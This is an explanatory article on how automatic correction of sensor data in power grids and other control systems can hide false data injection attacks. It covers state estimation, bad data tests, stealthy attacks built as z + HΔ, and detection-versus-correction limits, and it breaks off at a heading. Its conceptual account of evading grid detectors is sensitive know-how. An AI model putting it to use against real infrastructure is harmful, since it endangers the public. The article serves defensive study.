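# Attacks hidden by automatic AI correction of sensor data in critical infrastructure

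## How control rooms correct measurements automatically

The people who run electricity grids, water supply and other essential services work from control rooms that may be hundreds of kilometres from the equipment, so they depend on sensor readings. These readings are often wrong because instruments drift, communication links drop out, clocks slip, and technicians sometimes assign a signal to the wrong channel. Control-room software therefore cleans the data before anyone uses it. It removes or replaces readings that disagree with the rest and fills gaps, increasingly with machine learning. A *correction step* is any automatic stage that removes, replaces, rescales or fills in readings before use.

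Engineers designed these steps to handle accidental errors. In *false data injection*, by contrast, an attacker deliberately changes measurements to give operators a wrong picture of the system. Whether correction steps can absorb such readings without anyone noticing depends a good deal on how the correction works. Most of the evidence comes from power grids because their methods are the best documented.

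### From the sensor to the screen

Most grid measurements reach the control centre through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from the field every few seconds and sends commands back. At a substation, a device called a remote terminal unit measures voltage magnitudes and power flows for SCADA to collect.

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) works much faster. It reports phasors, which give the magnitude and phase angle of a voltage or current wave, each with a precise time stamp. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) describes how the unit filters the incoming analogue signal, digitises it, and computes the phasor against a clock locked to GPS. The unit sends 30 to 60 phasors a second to a phasor data concentrator, a computer that gathers the streams from many units. Local concentrators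 report to regional ones, and North America has more than 2,500 PMUs feeding such networks.

Some readings pass through several computers that can change them before they reach the grid operator. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, collects no field measurements itself. According to ERCOT's *Nodal ICCP Communication Handbook* (2025), every telemetered value comes from the control systems of companies in its market, and those systems may already have replaced the original reading with another value.

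At the control centre, software uses the readings for *state estimation*, which calculates the most likely condition of the whole grid from many imperfect measurements. This condition, or state, consists of the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every bus (a node where lines, generators or loads connect), from which the software can work out the power flow on every line. *JuliaGrid* (Cosovic, Kundacina et al., 2025), an open-source package for such calculations, divides the job into four routines. A topology processor uses the positions of circuit breakers to map how the grid is connected. Observability analysis checks whether the available measurements determine a unique state, and where they do not, stand-in values called *pseudo-measurements* fill the gaps. The estimator then computes the state. Finally, bad data analysis detects and removes outliers, and the estimator runs again.

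The result appears on operators' screens and feeds other programs, including those that select which generators should run and those that test whether the grid could survive the loss of a line. A mistake in correction therefore affects these programs as well as the display.

### The measurement model

In its simplest form the model behind state estimation is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H represents the physics of the network and gives the readings that perfect meters would produce for any given state. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (Jovicic and Hug, 2020) explains that this linear form is exact if all the data are PMU voltages and currents, with each phasor split into real and imaginary parts. Conventional power measurements depend on voltages in a nonlinear way,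 so software has to start from a guess, solve a linear approximation, and repeat until the answer stops changing.

A grid normally has *redundancy*, meaning more measurements than are needed to determine its state. Because every meter is slightly off, no single state fits all the readings, so the software usually estimates the state by weighted least squares. For any candidate state, it takes the difference between each reading and the value that state implies, squares it, and divides it by the variance of that meter's normal error. It then picks the state with the smallest total. A precise meter has a small variance, so its readings affect the estimate more than those of a crude one. In the linear case, the solution is x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z, where R is the table of error variances.

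The *residual*, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between a measurement z and the value Hx̂ that the estimated state x̂ implies for it.

For example, suppose three equally precise meters measure the same quantity and read 100, 101 and 99. H is then a column of ones, and weighted least squares reduces to the average, which is 100. The residuals are 0, 1 and −1.

If the first meter fails and reads 110, the average rises to 103.3 and the residuals become 6.7, −2.3 and −4.3. The 6.7 stands out, so the software drops the first reading, averages the other two, and gets back to 100. The faulty meter was wrong by 10, but its residual is only 6.7 because its reading raised the average. The higher average also made the two sound meters look less accurate than they were.

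### The bad data test

*Bad data detection* raises an alarm when residuals are too large to be explained by normal measurement noise. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes the widely used two-step version, in which a chi-square test detects the presence of bad data and a second test identifies the faulty measurement.

The chi-square test divides each residual by its meter's normal error, squares the results and adds them up. If the normal error in the example is 1 unit, the total is 2 for the healthy readings and 68.7 for the faulty set. With three meters and one unknown, noise alone pushes the total above 6 only about one time in twenty, so 68.7 triggers the alarm.

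To find the source, the software divides each residual by the standard deviation it would have under ordinary noise. This gives the normalised residual, |rᵢ| / √Ωᵢᵢ, where Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ. In the example, every Ωᵢᵢ equals 2/3, and the three normalised residuals are 8.2, 2.9 and 5.3. With a common threshold of 3, the third meter fails the test along with the broken one, although it is off by only one unit. The standard procedure therefore removes only the reading with the largest normalised residual and then starts over. On the second pass, the two remaining meters each have a normalised residual of 1.4, and the alarm clears.

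*pandapower* (2017), another open-source package, automates this loop. It removes the worst reading and repeats until the check passes or it can remove nothing more. Jovicic and Hug consider removing one reading at a time the method's main drawback, because a large grid with many bad readings needs many rounds of estimation.

The test measures how well the readings agree with one another, assuming that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. It cannot compare the readings with the true values, and errors that fit the physics of the network can leave the residuals unchanged.

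### Kinds of correction

The simplest correction is to remove a bad measurement, but the same test can also lead to repair. *Moving-Horizon State Estimation for Power Networks and Synchronous Generators* (2022) describes the most common test as one that "removes or compensates" suspicious measurements. Jovicic and Hug give a formula for compensation that estimates the error in the bad reading and subtracts it. In the three-meter case, the estimated error is 6.7 divided by 2/3, or 10, so the reading of 110 becomes 100.

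Compensation gives the same state estimate as removal but leaves different data behind. Removal leaves two readings and a gap, while compensation restores the full list of 100, 101, 99, which looks like the output of three working meters. The repaired value is the average of the other two, so it adds no information about the grid, and anyone who later opens a file with only the corrected values will find no sign of a fault.

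A gentler correction keeps the reading but gives it less weight. Under ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017), the estimator assigns lower confidence to data that arrive with a poor quality code. If the broken meter in the example had a tenth of the normal weight, the estimate would be 100.5 instead of 103.3. Software may also rescale a signal, shift it to remove a constant offset, or reduce its sampling rate.

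When telemetry fails, a typical or earlier value commonly replaces the reading. ERCOT's handbook requires companies to send the last good value when a reading goes stale or invalid. *ERCOT's experiences in using pseudo measurements in state estimation* (Boddeti, Obadina and colleagues, 2011) describes the need to substitute pseudo-measurements whenever the estimator loses its normal inputs. People make some of these substitutions by hand. Under ERCOT's operating rules (2022), if a telemetry fault makes the state estimator's solution invalid and the responsible company cannot deal with it within 10 minutes of notification, the company agrees verbally with ERCOT on a "best assumed" value and enters it. At least two people then know that the value is an assumption, though it may be no better than one a program would choose.

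Researchers now use machine learning to fill gaps in sensor data because so much of it is missing or unusable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Neural Network with Auxiliary Task Learning*, report that roughly 10% to 30% of PMU measurements at China Southern Power Grid are anomalous or missing in daily operation. Their method trains a neural network on the patterns that link nearby PMUs and successive moments. A mask records which measurements arrived, and the software keeps those unchanged and fills in the rest with the network's predictions. This rule is sensible for ordinary outages, but it also leaves a false reading unchanged if it arrives on time, and the network may then use that reading to estimate missing values from nearby PMUs.

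*Learned estimators* go furthest, because they merge correction with estimation. A learned estimator is a neural network trained to map measurements directly to the state of the grid. Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tried one on a US utility's PMU data in *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System*. They also replace outlying inputs with values from the training phase before the network runs.

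In theory, such a network approximates the conditional mean E[x|z], the average of all the states that could have produced the readings, weighted by how probable each one is given past operation. This reduces noise by pulling readings towards historical values. Suppose a quantity has historically stayed around 100 with a spread of 2, and a single meter with a normal error of 1 now reads 110. If both spreads follow bell curves, the conditional mean is 108, two units closer to the historical value than the reading was. The estimator rejected nothing, so there is no event to log, even though no instrument reported 108. Engineers can still compute a residual by comparing the output with the raw input, but they have to build that comparison in, whereas least squares produces the residual automatically.

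### Flagged and silent correction

Any of these methods can be used with or without a flag, and the arithmetic may be identical either way. In *flagged correction*, a marker stays with the value to show the operator that it is a substitute. In *silent correction*, the operator has no flag and no record of the original value, and so cannot find out that the software intervened.

ERCOT's handbook describes how its system flags substituted values. Each value carries one code for its validity (valid, held, suspect or not valid) and another for its current source (a field device, a calculation, a state estimator or a person). The system compares the current source with the normal one. If a point that usually comes from a field device now comes from a state estimator, the system marks it "SE_REPLACED". It has similar marks for calculated and manual substitutes.

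The codes show where a substitute value came from but do not include the reading it replaced, so an investigator who wants to compare the two needs the sending company's own archive. The scheme also depends on the sender labelling its data correctly. ERCOT makes an exception for systems that report every value as telemetered, even when an operator always types it in.

Data from phasor measurement units (PMUs) have had a weaker scheme for marking changes. Under the 2011 version of the data standard, IEEE C37.118.2, each unit sends one 16-bit status word for all of its signals. One bit means "data modified", and it covers interpolation, reconstruction of lost points, offset adjustment and error correction. *C37 Status and Quality Flags* (2015), a presentation from the grid operator PJM, reports a review of the flags by a task force of grid operators, utilities and vendors. The task force found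 that users wanted to tell measured values from calculated, filtered or modified ones. It recommended that everyone use the modified flag, that downstream users get unmodified data by default, and that systems preserve the source data where appropriate.

Field records from 2016 and 2017 suggest that the flags were unreliable then. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Synchrophasor Status Word as Data Quality Indicator*, examined 11 terabytes of this data from 188 PMUs in the eastern United States. When a value was physically unreasonable, such as a frequency above 70 hertz or a negative voltage magnitude, the status word was zero, meaning "no problem", in 99.76% of cases. It was also zero in 84.75% of cases where some of a unit's key measurements were missing, and in 51.31% of cases where all of them were missing.

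These figures cover faults, not attacks, and they measure missing error flags, which differ slightly from missing correction flags. The modified flag was in use, since 97 of the PMUs produced a common status pattern that included it. But Cheng and colleagues also point out that concentrators may fill gaps with interpolated data and can change status bits without leaving a record. A clean status word in this dataset is therefore poor evidence that the data is unaltered.

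The 2024 revision of the standard addresses part of the problem. Quanta Technology's *C37.118.2* (2025), a presentation by an engineering consultancy, lists new markers that can identify an individual signal's value as modified, repeated, estimated, unreasonable, or inconsistent with nearby observations. But the markers are optional, and old equipment will remain in service for years. A concentrator can translate the new format into the 2011 one for an older control centre, but the 2011 format has no field for signal-level markers, so the translation drops them.

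Translation between protocols is a recognised weak point. iTeh Standards' *EN 62361-2:2013* (2013) describes a standard that exists partly to document where this translation loses or alters quality information.

A data-quality flag can reach the control room intact and still lose detail on the operator's screen. Oracle's *Understanding SCADA Measurements*, a manual for network management software, lists separate codes for stale, suspect, estimated and manually entered values, among others. According to Oracle's *SCADA Data Quality Codes and Colors*, one of the company's display tools shows valid data on a green background, and both suspect and invalid data on the same red. An operator who goes by colour alone can see that a reading has a problem, but not whether it is suspect or invalid.

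### Three ways correction can fail under attack

An attacker's false reading can meet a correction step with three bad outcomes. They need different remedies, so it is worth keeping them apart.

*Unrecorded removal* happens when the software correctly discards a false reading but keeps no record of it. The estimate is right (in the three-meter example, it returns to 100), but the operators lose the warning. If someone planted the 110, they still have access to the meter, and nobody has a reason to investigate. Compensation is worse than removal here because it also fills the gap in the data. Keeping the original values and flagging every change would preserve the evidence, although flags alone may not attract much attention on a network where a tenth or more of the PMU data are faulty on a normal day.

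In a *false acceptance*, the false reading fits the model well enough to pass. A *stealthy attack* is a manipulation that stays within the limits of the detector in use. No alarm goes off, the estimate is wrong, and later steps may use the false value to fill gaps or judge other readings. A log of corrections doesn't help, because the software corrected nothing. Defenders need independent information to check the readings against.

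In a *false rejection*, the correction step discards a true reading. It removes the reading with the largest residual, which is the one that agrees least with the rest. If enough of the other readings are false and consistent with one another, the discarded reading can be the accurate one. Removing it makes the estimate less accurate, and if the software flags the reading, the maintenance crew goes to a working device. False rejection can also occur without an attacker, when a sensor correctly reports a rare disturbance and the software replaces the reading with a typical value.

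## Which false readings a consistency check cannot see

The bad data test misses any error that all the readings share. Suppose every reading in the three-meter example rises by 10, from 100, 101 and 99 to 110, 111 and 109. The estimate rises from 100 to 110, but the residuals are still 0, 1 and −1. The chi-square total is still 2, compared with 68.7 when a single meter was wrong by 10, so no alarm goes off.

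The software has not malfunctioned. If the true quantity had risen by 10, three accurate meters would have given these same readings, and the estimator should have followed them. An estimator that tracks real changes has to accept any set of readings that a real change could produce.

### The result for power grids

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), a longer version of a 2009 conference paper, showed that the same is true of a whole grid. Engineers' existing methods for handling several interacting bad measurements, which seemed to cover malicious readings too, all assumed that bad measurements make the squared residuals large. That assumption fails when the false readings together match another possible state of the grid.

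The algebra is short. Suppose the readings change by exactly what the model predicts for a change Δ in the state, so that z becomes z + HΔ. The least-squares estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + Δ, and the new residual is

(z + HΔ) − H(x̂ + Δ) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The chi-square test and the search for the largest normalised residual both work from residuals alone, so neither gives a different result. Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help either, because the residual hasn't grown.

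Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe this geometrically in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*. The residual is what remains of the readings after the software subtracts everything that some state could produce. With m readings and n unknowns, the readings can change in m independent directions, and n of those do not change the residual. The three-meter example has one such direction, the common shift. Adding meters would not remove it, but more readings would have to change together.

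In a grid, the matching change is more complicated than a common shift. If the voltage angle at one bus were different, the flow on each connected line would differ by an amount that depends on the line, and false readings have to reproduce all of these differences. They can be confined to a small area, since most buses connect to only a few others. In simulations on a standard 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that falsifying ten meters was usually enough to change the estimate of one chosen state variable.

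### What an attacker would need

The result depends on two conditions, both of which Liu and colleagues call "nontrivial". First, the attacker must know the network's current configuration, including which lines are in service. Maintenance and unexpected outages change this often, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Second, the attacker must be able to change enough readings, either at the meters, many of which are in protected substations, or on their way to the estimator.

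In the three-meter example, an attacker who controls too few meters to avoid detection can still corrupt the result. If only the first two readings rise by 10, the meters show 110, 111 and 99. The average is 106.7, and the chi-square total of 88.7 sets off the alarm. But the third meter, the only accurate one, has the largest residual, so the software drops it, averages the two false readings to get 110.5, and detects no further error. This is a false rejection, and if the correction is silent, the operators never learn of the alarm.

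Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is in practice. Traditional bad data detection still catches false readings that don't match a possible state of the grid, so Bo (2025), in *A Review of Detection, Evolution, and Data Reconstruction Strategies*, overstates the threat by calling it "completely ineffective" against these attacks. Bo also considers control centres much harder to break into than other parts of the system, and rates attacks on the grid's dedicated fibre networks as very unlikely.

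*N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes the most detailed case for doubting that a false estimate would lead to physical damage. Many earlier studies had assumed a simplified program for choosing generator outputs. Real control centres also simulate the loss of individual lines and generators, and they run the grid so that no single loss would overload anything else. Engineers call this N−1 reliability.

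Chu and colleagues simulated such a control centre on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses. Attacks based on the simplified program caused no overloads, even at peak load. The team then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the control centre's software and tested 25 lines and transformers that would be close to their limits if another component failed. The attacks could overload 8 of them, but only if a particular other component also failed, and most of the overloads were within 10% of the limit. In one case the attacker had to control the measurements in almost half the system. The researchers argue that someone able to cause the other failure physically could trip several lines and would not need false data.

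This is compatible with the figure of ten meters, which may be enough to falsify one state variable. Changing the dispatch of a large grid enough to overload a line is much harder. The attacks by Chu and colleagues did deceive the simulated operators. In one case nothing had yet overloaded and the control-room software showed no problem, but the loss of one line would have pushed another to 112.2% of its limit.

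The study covers only one kind of damage and one synthetic grid. That grid had plenty of spare capacity, with its most heavily loaded component at about 77% of its limit at the peak hour. A more congested grid might do worse. Neither simulation captures how people might change the outcome, and Liu and colleagues note that experienced operators may recognise that something is wrong.

### Nonlinear models and partial knowledge

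Liu and colleagues used the DC model, a linear approximation in which the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. Conventional state estimation usually uses the more accurate AC model, z = h(x) + e, in which a nonlinear function h replaces the matrix H. Chu and colleagues state that the residual test likewise cannot distinguish false readings from true ones in this model if the false readings equal what h would give for another state, plus ordinary noise.

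Nonlinearity makes such a match harder to achieve, because the required change in the readings depends on the current state. On a line whose flow is 100 megawatts times the sine of the angle difference, raising that difference from 0 to 0.1 radians adds 10 megawatts, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 8.5. An attacker who assumed 10 in both cases would be off by 1.5 megawatts in the second, and that error would contribute to the residuals. Across a large grid, such errors can raise an alarm or force the attacker to make smaller changes. Estimators that use only PMU voltages and currents lack this protection, because their linear model is exact.

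Incomplete or outdated knowledge of the network has a similar effect. Suppose an attacker tries to raise all three meter readings together but gets one wrong, and the readings become 110, 111 and 106. The chi-square total rises from 2 to 14, above the alarm level of 6. Smaller changes produce smaller mismatches, so an attacker with partial knowledge may still avoid the alarm, but is limited in how far they can move the estimate.

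Keeping the network model secret therefore helps but is not enough, because earlier studies showed that an attacker might infer parts of it from past measurements. Li, Xiao and colleagues expect such attacks to be weaker when the attacker has few samples, access to only some meters, or data from before the grid changed. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review of the field, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat full knowledge of the system as a worst-case benchmark and note that real attackers may know only part of the system or nothing about it. As a rough guide, they treat attacks that require compromising fewer components as more likely.

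Errors in the operator's model help the attacker. They enlarge the residuals of good data, so engineers have to set a higher threshold to avoid constant false alarms. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019) finds that engineers also need a higher threshold when they don't know the exact distribution of the noise, and that larger manipulations then pass without an alarm.

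### Systems that change over time

The standard bad data test examines one set of readings at a time. A monitor can also check whether the current readings could have followed from earlier ones, because tanks fill and generators speed up according to known physical laws. If the three meters measure a water level in centimetres and the pumps can raise it by at most 2 centimetres a minute, the level cannot jump from 100 to 110 within seconds, even if all three readings agree.

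In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) worked out what such monitors can detect in principle. They call an attack *undetectable* if the system could have produced the same readings with no attack, under some normal operating condition. This is a stricter condition than stealth, which depends on the detector in use, because an undetectable attack defeats every monitor of a given class.

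The definition depends on what information the monitor uses. A *static monitor*, such as the bad data test, checks each moment separately, so each set of readings only has to match some possible state. A *dynamic monitor* uses the equations that govern the system over time, so the entire record has to match a single normal history. The difference is large for attacks on the physical process itself. If someone opens a valve and the sensors correctly report the falling level, every snapshot is consistent and a static monitor detects nothing. A dynamic monitor can detect that the level is falling faster than the recorded flows would cause.

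Some attacks remain undetectable even then. They use *zero dynamics*, movements inside a system that leave every sensor reading unchanged. If one scale weighs two water tanks together, pumping water from one tank to the other changes both levels but not the reading, so no analysis of that reading can reveal the transfer. A scale under each tank would reveal it. Anand and colleagues simulate a related case with seven connected tanks, where the operator measures the level in one tank but cares about the level in another. False commands badly disturb the unmeasured tank without setting off an alarm.

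A monitor can also send a test signal into the system and look for the expected response. This catches an attacker who replays old recordings, because they lack that response. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that test signals give no extra protection in the worst case. In a linear system, the response to the test is added to the rest of the output, so the test can't expose an attack that was already undetectable. Their attacker knows the whole system and its exact state at all times, so these results show that such attacks are possible but give little indication of how likely they are.

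To correct readings, the software has to identify which ones are false, and Pasqualetti and colleagues show that this is harder than detecting that some are. Some set of k false signals cannot be identified whenever some set of at most 2k signals can support an undetectable attack. In the three-meter case, an undetectable attack has to change all three meters, so one false reading can be identified (2 × 1 < 3), but two may not be. The readings 110, 111 and 99 are as consistent with two false meters as with one. The software chose the explanation with fewer faults, which is sensible when faults are accidental but was wrong in this case.

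### How much harm stays below the alarm threshold

Every detector has to tolerate ordinary noise, so an attacker can also enlarge the residuals slightly without raising an alarm. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) treats some stealthy attacks as unavoidable whatever the settings of the detector it studies, and therefore designs the detector to minimise the damage they can do. In many systems, that damage has a limit that can be calculated.

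Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, derive a limit that holds even if the attacker controls every sensor. Their estimator predicts each reading from a model of the system and uses the residual to adjust its estimate. An alarm goes off if the residual exceeds a threshold ν. The error under attack is then at most

G₁ε + G₂ν

where ε is the largest natural disturbance, and G₁ and G₂ are the most that the system can amplify disturbances and false residuals. The attacker's strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so engineers can calculate the limit in advance.

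In a simple example, a tank's level returns towards normal at a rate of 0.5 per minute, so a deviation of 10 centimetres initially shrinks by 5 centimetres a minute. Disturbances push the level by up to 0.5 centimetres a minute, and the sensor is off by up to 1 centimetre. The estimator adjusts its estimate by 1 centimetre a minute for each centimetre of residual. In normal operation, the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 centimetre and the residual never exceeds 2 centimetres, so a threshold of 2 centimetres causes no false alarms. An attacker who keeps the residual within that threshold can push the estimate's error to (0.5 + 2)/0.5, or 5 centimetres. A safety system that allows for an error of only 1 centimetre would then have too small a margin.

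Halving the threshold would cut the limit to 3 centimetres, but ordinary noise would then cause some false alarms. Stafström and colleagues find this trade-off more generally. If the threshold is high enough to prevent all false alarms, the guaranteed limit under attack is never below the limit without an attack and is usually above it. Engineers can also make the estimator rely less on its sensors, but this makes it somewhat less accurate in everyday use.

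The hidden error can grow without limit in a plant that doesn't settle by itself. If the tank were such a plant, the 0.5 in the denominator would be zero. For unstable plants, Stafström and colleagues recommend a local controller to stabilise the equipment.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, derive a limit that applies to any detector. They measure stealth by ε (unrelated to the disturbance above), which describes how quickly evidence of the attack builds up. When ε is 0.01, a detector that keeps catching the attack can reduce its false alarm probability no faster than about e^(−0.01k) after k readings. For a system with one sensor, the added squared error is at most (δ − 1) times the normal variance of the residual, where δ is the solution of δ = 2ε + 1 + ln δ that is at least 1.

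At ε = 0 the added error is zero, so an attack that no detector could distinguish from normal operation does no harm by this measure. The limit on added error then rises steeply, to 0.21 at ε = 0.01 and 0.77 at ε = 0.1. An attack that leaves little detectable evidence can therefore add a fair amount of error.

The zero does not contradict the three-meter example, where a shift of 10 left no trace in the residuals, because Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker changes the commands sent to the equipment while the sensors still send true readings. They also assume a linear system with bell-curve noise and no hidden movements like those in the two-tank example. Their result is reassuring about false commands in such a system, but it does not cover a control centre whose sensor data are false.

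The choice of alarm test also affects which false readings escape detection. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, propose comparing detectors by the worst harm an undetected attacker can do at a given rate of false alarms. They find that tests that use past residuals do better than tests of a single moment, which most earlier research used. If the residual stays at 1.8 and the threshold is 2, a single-moment test never raises an alarm. A cumulative test might subtract 1 from each residual and add up the results, resetting the sum to zero if it turns negative. Starting from zero, the sum grows by 0.8 with each reading and passes an alarm level of 5 on the seventh. Urbina and colleagues also found false sensor readings easier to hide than false commands.

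Operators expect a certain number of false alarms, but investigating only when the number rises is unsafe. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) shows that if the defender monitors only how often alarms occur, an attacker can make some residuals arbitrarily large while keeping the usual alarm rate, and the potential harm has no limit. Recording the size of the residual with each alarm would expose such an attack.

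## Why correcting errors leaves less capacity to detect them

When the three meters read 110, 111 and 99, the bad data test correctly raised an alarm. The correction step then removed the accurate reading, and the alarm cleared. Detection and correction both rely on redundancy, and redundancy used for correction is no longer available for detection. Coding theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data reliably, quantifies this trade-off exactly, and control theorists have proved a closely analogous result for sensors.

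### Five copies of one value

An error-correcting code stores a message in redundant form, so only some strings of symbols are valid. The simplest code repeats the message. If a computer stores the value 100 five times, a string is valid only when all five entries match. The *minimum distance* d of a code is the smallest number of entries in which two valid strings can differ. Five 100s and five 110s differ in every entry, so this code has d = 5.

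Software that reads an invalid string can either raise an alarm or change the string to a valid one. Suppose it makes the change when at most t entries have to be altered, and raises an alarm otherwise. It then corrects any t errors. *Sphere Packing and Shannon's Theorem*, a chapter of university lecture notes, gives the condition under which it also never passes off a wrong value as good after e or fewer errors, where e is at least t:

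t + e < d

After e errors, the string differs from the true one in e entries. If it is now within t entries of some other valid string, the software makes the remaining changes itself and produces that wrong string. Every other valid string differs from the true one in at least d entries, so this can't happen while t + e is smaller than d.

With five copies, the condition gives three possible settings:

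| Wrong copies the software corrects | Wrong copies it is sure to correct or report | Matching wrong copies it accepts as the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 4 | 5 |
| 1 | up to 3 | 4 or 5 |
| 2 | up to 2 | 3, 4 or 5 |

Suppose three of five copies of a value change from 100 to 110. Software that makes no corrections raises an alarm because the copies disagree. Software that corrects one error also raises an alarm, because changing one copy can't make all five match. Software that corrects two errors changes the two true copies to 110 and raises no alarm. This is a false rejection, and if the correction is silent, the file now holds five matching copies of the wrong value.

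The table shows the worst case. Three wrong copies that differ from one another, such as 110, 120 and 130, would still trigger the alarm at every setting. Independent faults rarely produce the same wrong number, but someone who changes the copies deliberately can make them match.

Storing more copies allows software to correct or detect more errors, but the trade-off remains. The lecture notes give the example of a single binary digit stored 26 times. If the software corrects up to 12 errors, 14 errors are enough to produce the wrong digit without an alarm. If it corrects up to 11, it takes 15 errors, and if it corrects none, all 26 copies have to be wrong. Engineers choose how many errors to correct by assuming that a few errors are more likely than many, but an attacker with access to a shared data link may be able to change many readings almost as easily as one.

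Missing data use up less redundancy than false data. With a code of minimum distance d, software can fill in up to d − 1 missing entries if it knows where they are. With five copies of a reading, it can restore four blanks but correct only two wrong values. A quality flag that correctly marks a bad reading therefore saves a measurable amount of redundancy, because it turns an error in an unknown place into a blank in a known one.

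### The counterpart for sensors

Sensors in a grid or a water plant don't all measure the same quantity, but physical laws link their readings, which creates redundancy. *Secure state estimation* is the branch of control theory that studies when software can work out the true state if an attacker controls some of the sensors and nobody knows which. *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks* (Chong and Kuijper, 2016) defines a *security index*, δ, which is the equivalent of minimum distance. It is the smallest number of sensors whose readings differ between two different states. For the three meters, δ is 3 because any change in the quantity they measure changes all three readings.

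Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, prove the conditions for detection and correction side by side:

- Software can detect every attack on up to q sensors if and only if the other sensors still determine the state after the removal of any q. This is the same as q < δ.
- Software can correct every attack on up to q sensors if and only if the other sensors still determine the state after the removal of any 2q. This is the same as 2q < δ.

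Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi showed in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) that q false sensors can be corrected if and only if every nonzero state affects more than 2q sensors. No method can therefore guarantee correction once half the sensors are false. Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha proved the equivalent for continuous-time systems in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks* (2015). If an attacker may control M of N sensors, correction requires that N exceed 2M and that every set of at least N − 2M sensors determine the state by itself. They describe the factor of two as "somewhat unexpected", having expected to need only N > M, since some sensors have to be sound.

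If four meters measuring the same quantity read 100, 100, 110 and 110, the true value may be 100, with the last two meters false, or 110, with the first two false. The control room receives the same four numbers in both cases, so any correction method must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. It can still detect an error, because the meters disagree. Pasqualetti and colleagues' result on identifying false signals rests on the same ambiguity.

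The rule for combining correction and detection also carries over. By the same distance argument, software that corrects t false sensors is guaranteed to correct or report e of them only if t + e < δ. With three meters and no correction, it can report two false readings. Once it removes one reading automatically, it is guaranteed to correct or report only one false reading, which is why the readings 110, 111 and 99 led to a wrong estimate. *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) shows that an attacker can make the automatic removal of bad data in power grids discard meters that report correctly.

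The total number of sensors can give a false impression of safety. Suppose six meters monitor two unconnected tanks, three on each. A change in one tank's level affects only three meters, so δ is 3 and the software can correct only one false meter. Counting all six meters would wrongly suggest that it could correct two, because six is more than twice two. The same applies to a large grid. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, ten false meters out of 1,122 were usually enough to change one state variable without an alarm. Where that holds, no method can guarantee to correct five false readings, and software that corrects four is guaranteed to detect at most five.

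A code's designer can choose its minimum distance, but Chong and Kuijper point out that the physical system largely fixes the security index, δ. Taking readings over time may raise it. In one of their examples, two quantities change at different known rates, and one sensor measures their sum while another measures their difference. A single pair of readings has no redundancy, because any two numbers fit some state. After several readings, each sensor's record alone determines both quantities, so δ rises to 2. The software can then detect one false sensor but can't correct its readings.

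Redundancy also varies within a system, and the index reflects only the least redundant part. If one tank has five meters and another has two, δ is 2 and the software cannot guarantee to correct even one false reading across the whole system, although it can correct two on the first tank. Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, prove more generally that with up to q false readings in unknown places, software can still recover exactly the linear quantities that remain determined whichever 2q readings are removed. If the operator knows which q readings are false, the software loses only what those readings contributed. Engineers could use this to work out which parts of a grid a correction step can protect, but the calculation is NP-hard in general, so it may be impractical for a large grid.

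### What the theorems assume

These theorems assume that the system is linear, that the defender knows its equations exactly, and that uncompromised sensors have no noise. They also assume that the attacker can make false readings of any size but controls the same set of sensors throughout. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) defends this last assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation, and that an attacker who controls one will probably keep it.

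The factor of two doesn't depend on linearity. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) gives sufficient conditions for correction in nonlinear systems, which again include that the total number of sensors is more than twice the number compromised.

With noise, exact recovery is impossible, and the guarantee becomes a limit on the error. Suppose each of three meters is off by at most 1 unit when sound. Lee and colleagues' rule then raises an alarm if any residual exceeds √3, or about 1.7. If no alarm goes off and at least one meter is sound, the estimate is within about 1.7 units of that meter's reading, which is within 1 unit of the truth. The estimate is therefore off by at most about 2.7 units, even if the other two meters give false readings.

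The theorems also place no limit on computing time. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard in general. Lee and colleagues narrow the search to sets of q sensors, but a grid with 1,122 meters has about 15 trillion sets of five. Control rooms use faster methods, such as removing the reading with the largest normalised residual, and these may fail before the number of false readings reaches the theoretical limit, which is the best that any method could do.

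Protection can end abruptly once the 2q condition no longer holds. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies this condition to safety monitors for machine-learning controllers in mobile networks. As more sensors give false readings, the estimated state may lose accuracy only gradually, but the monitor's safety guarantee "fails discontinuously".

### Learned correction has no fixed limit

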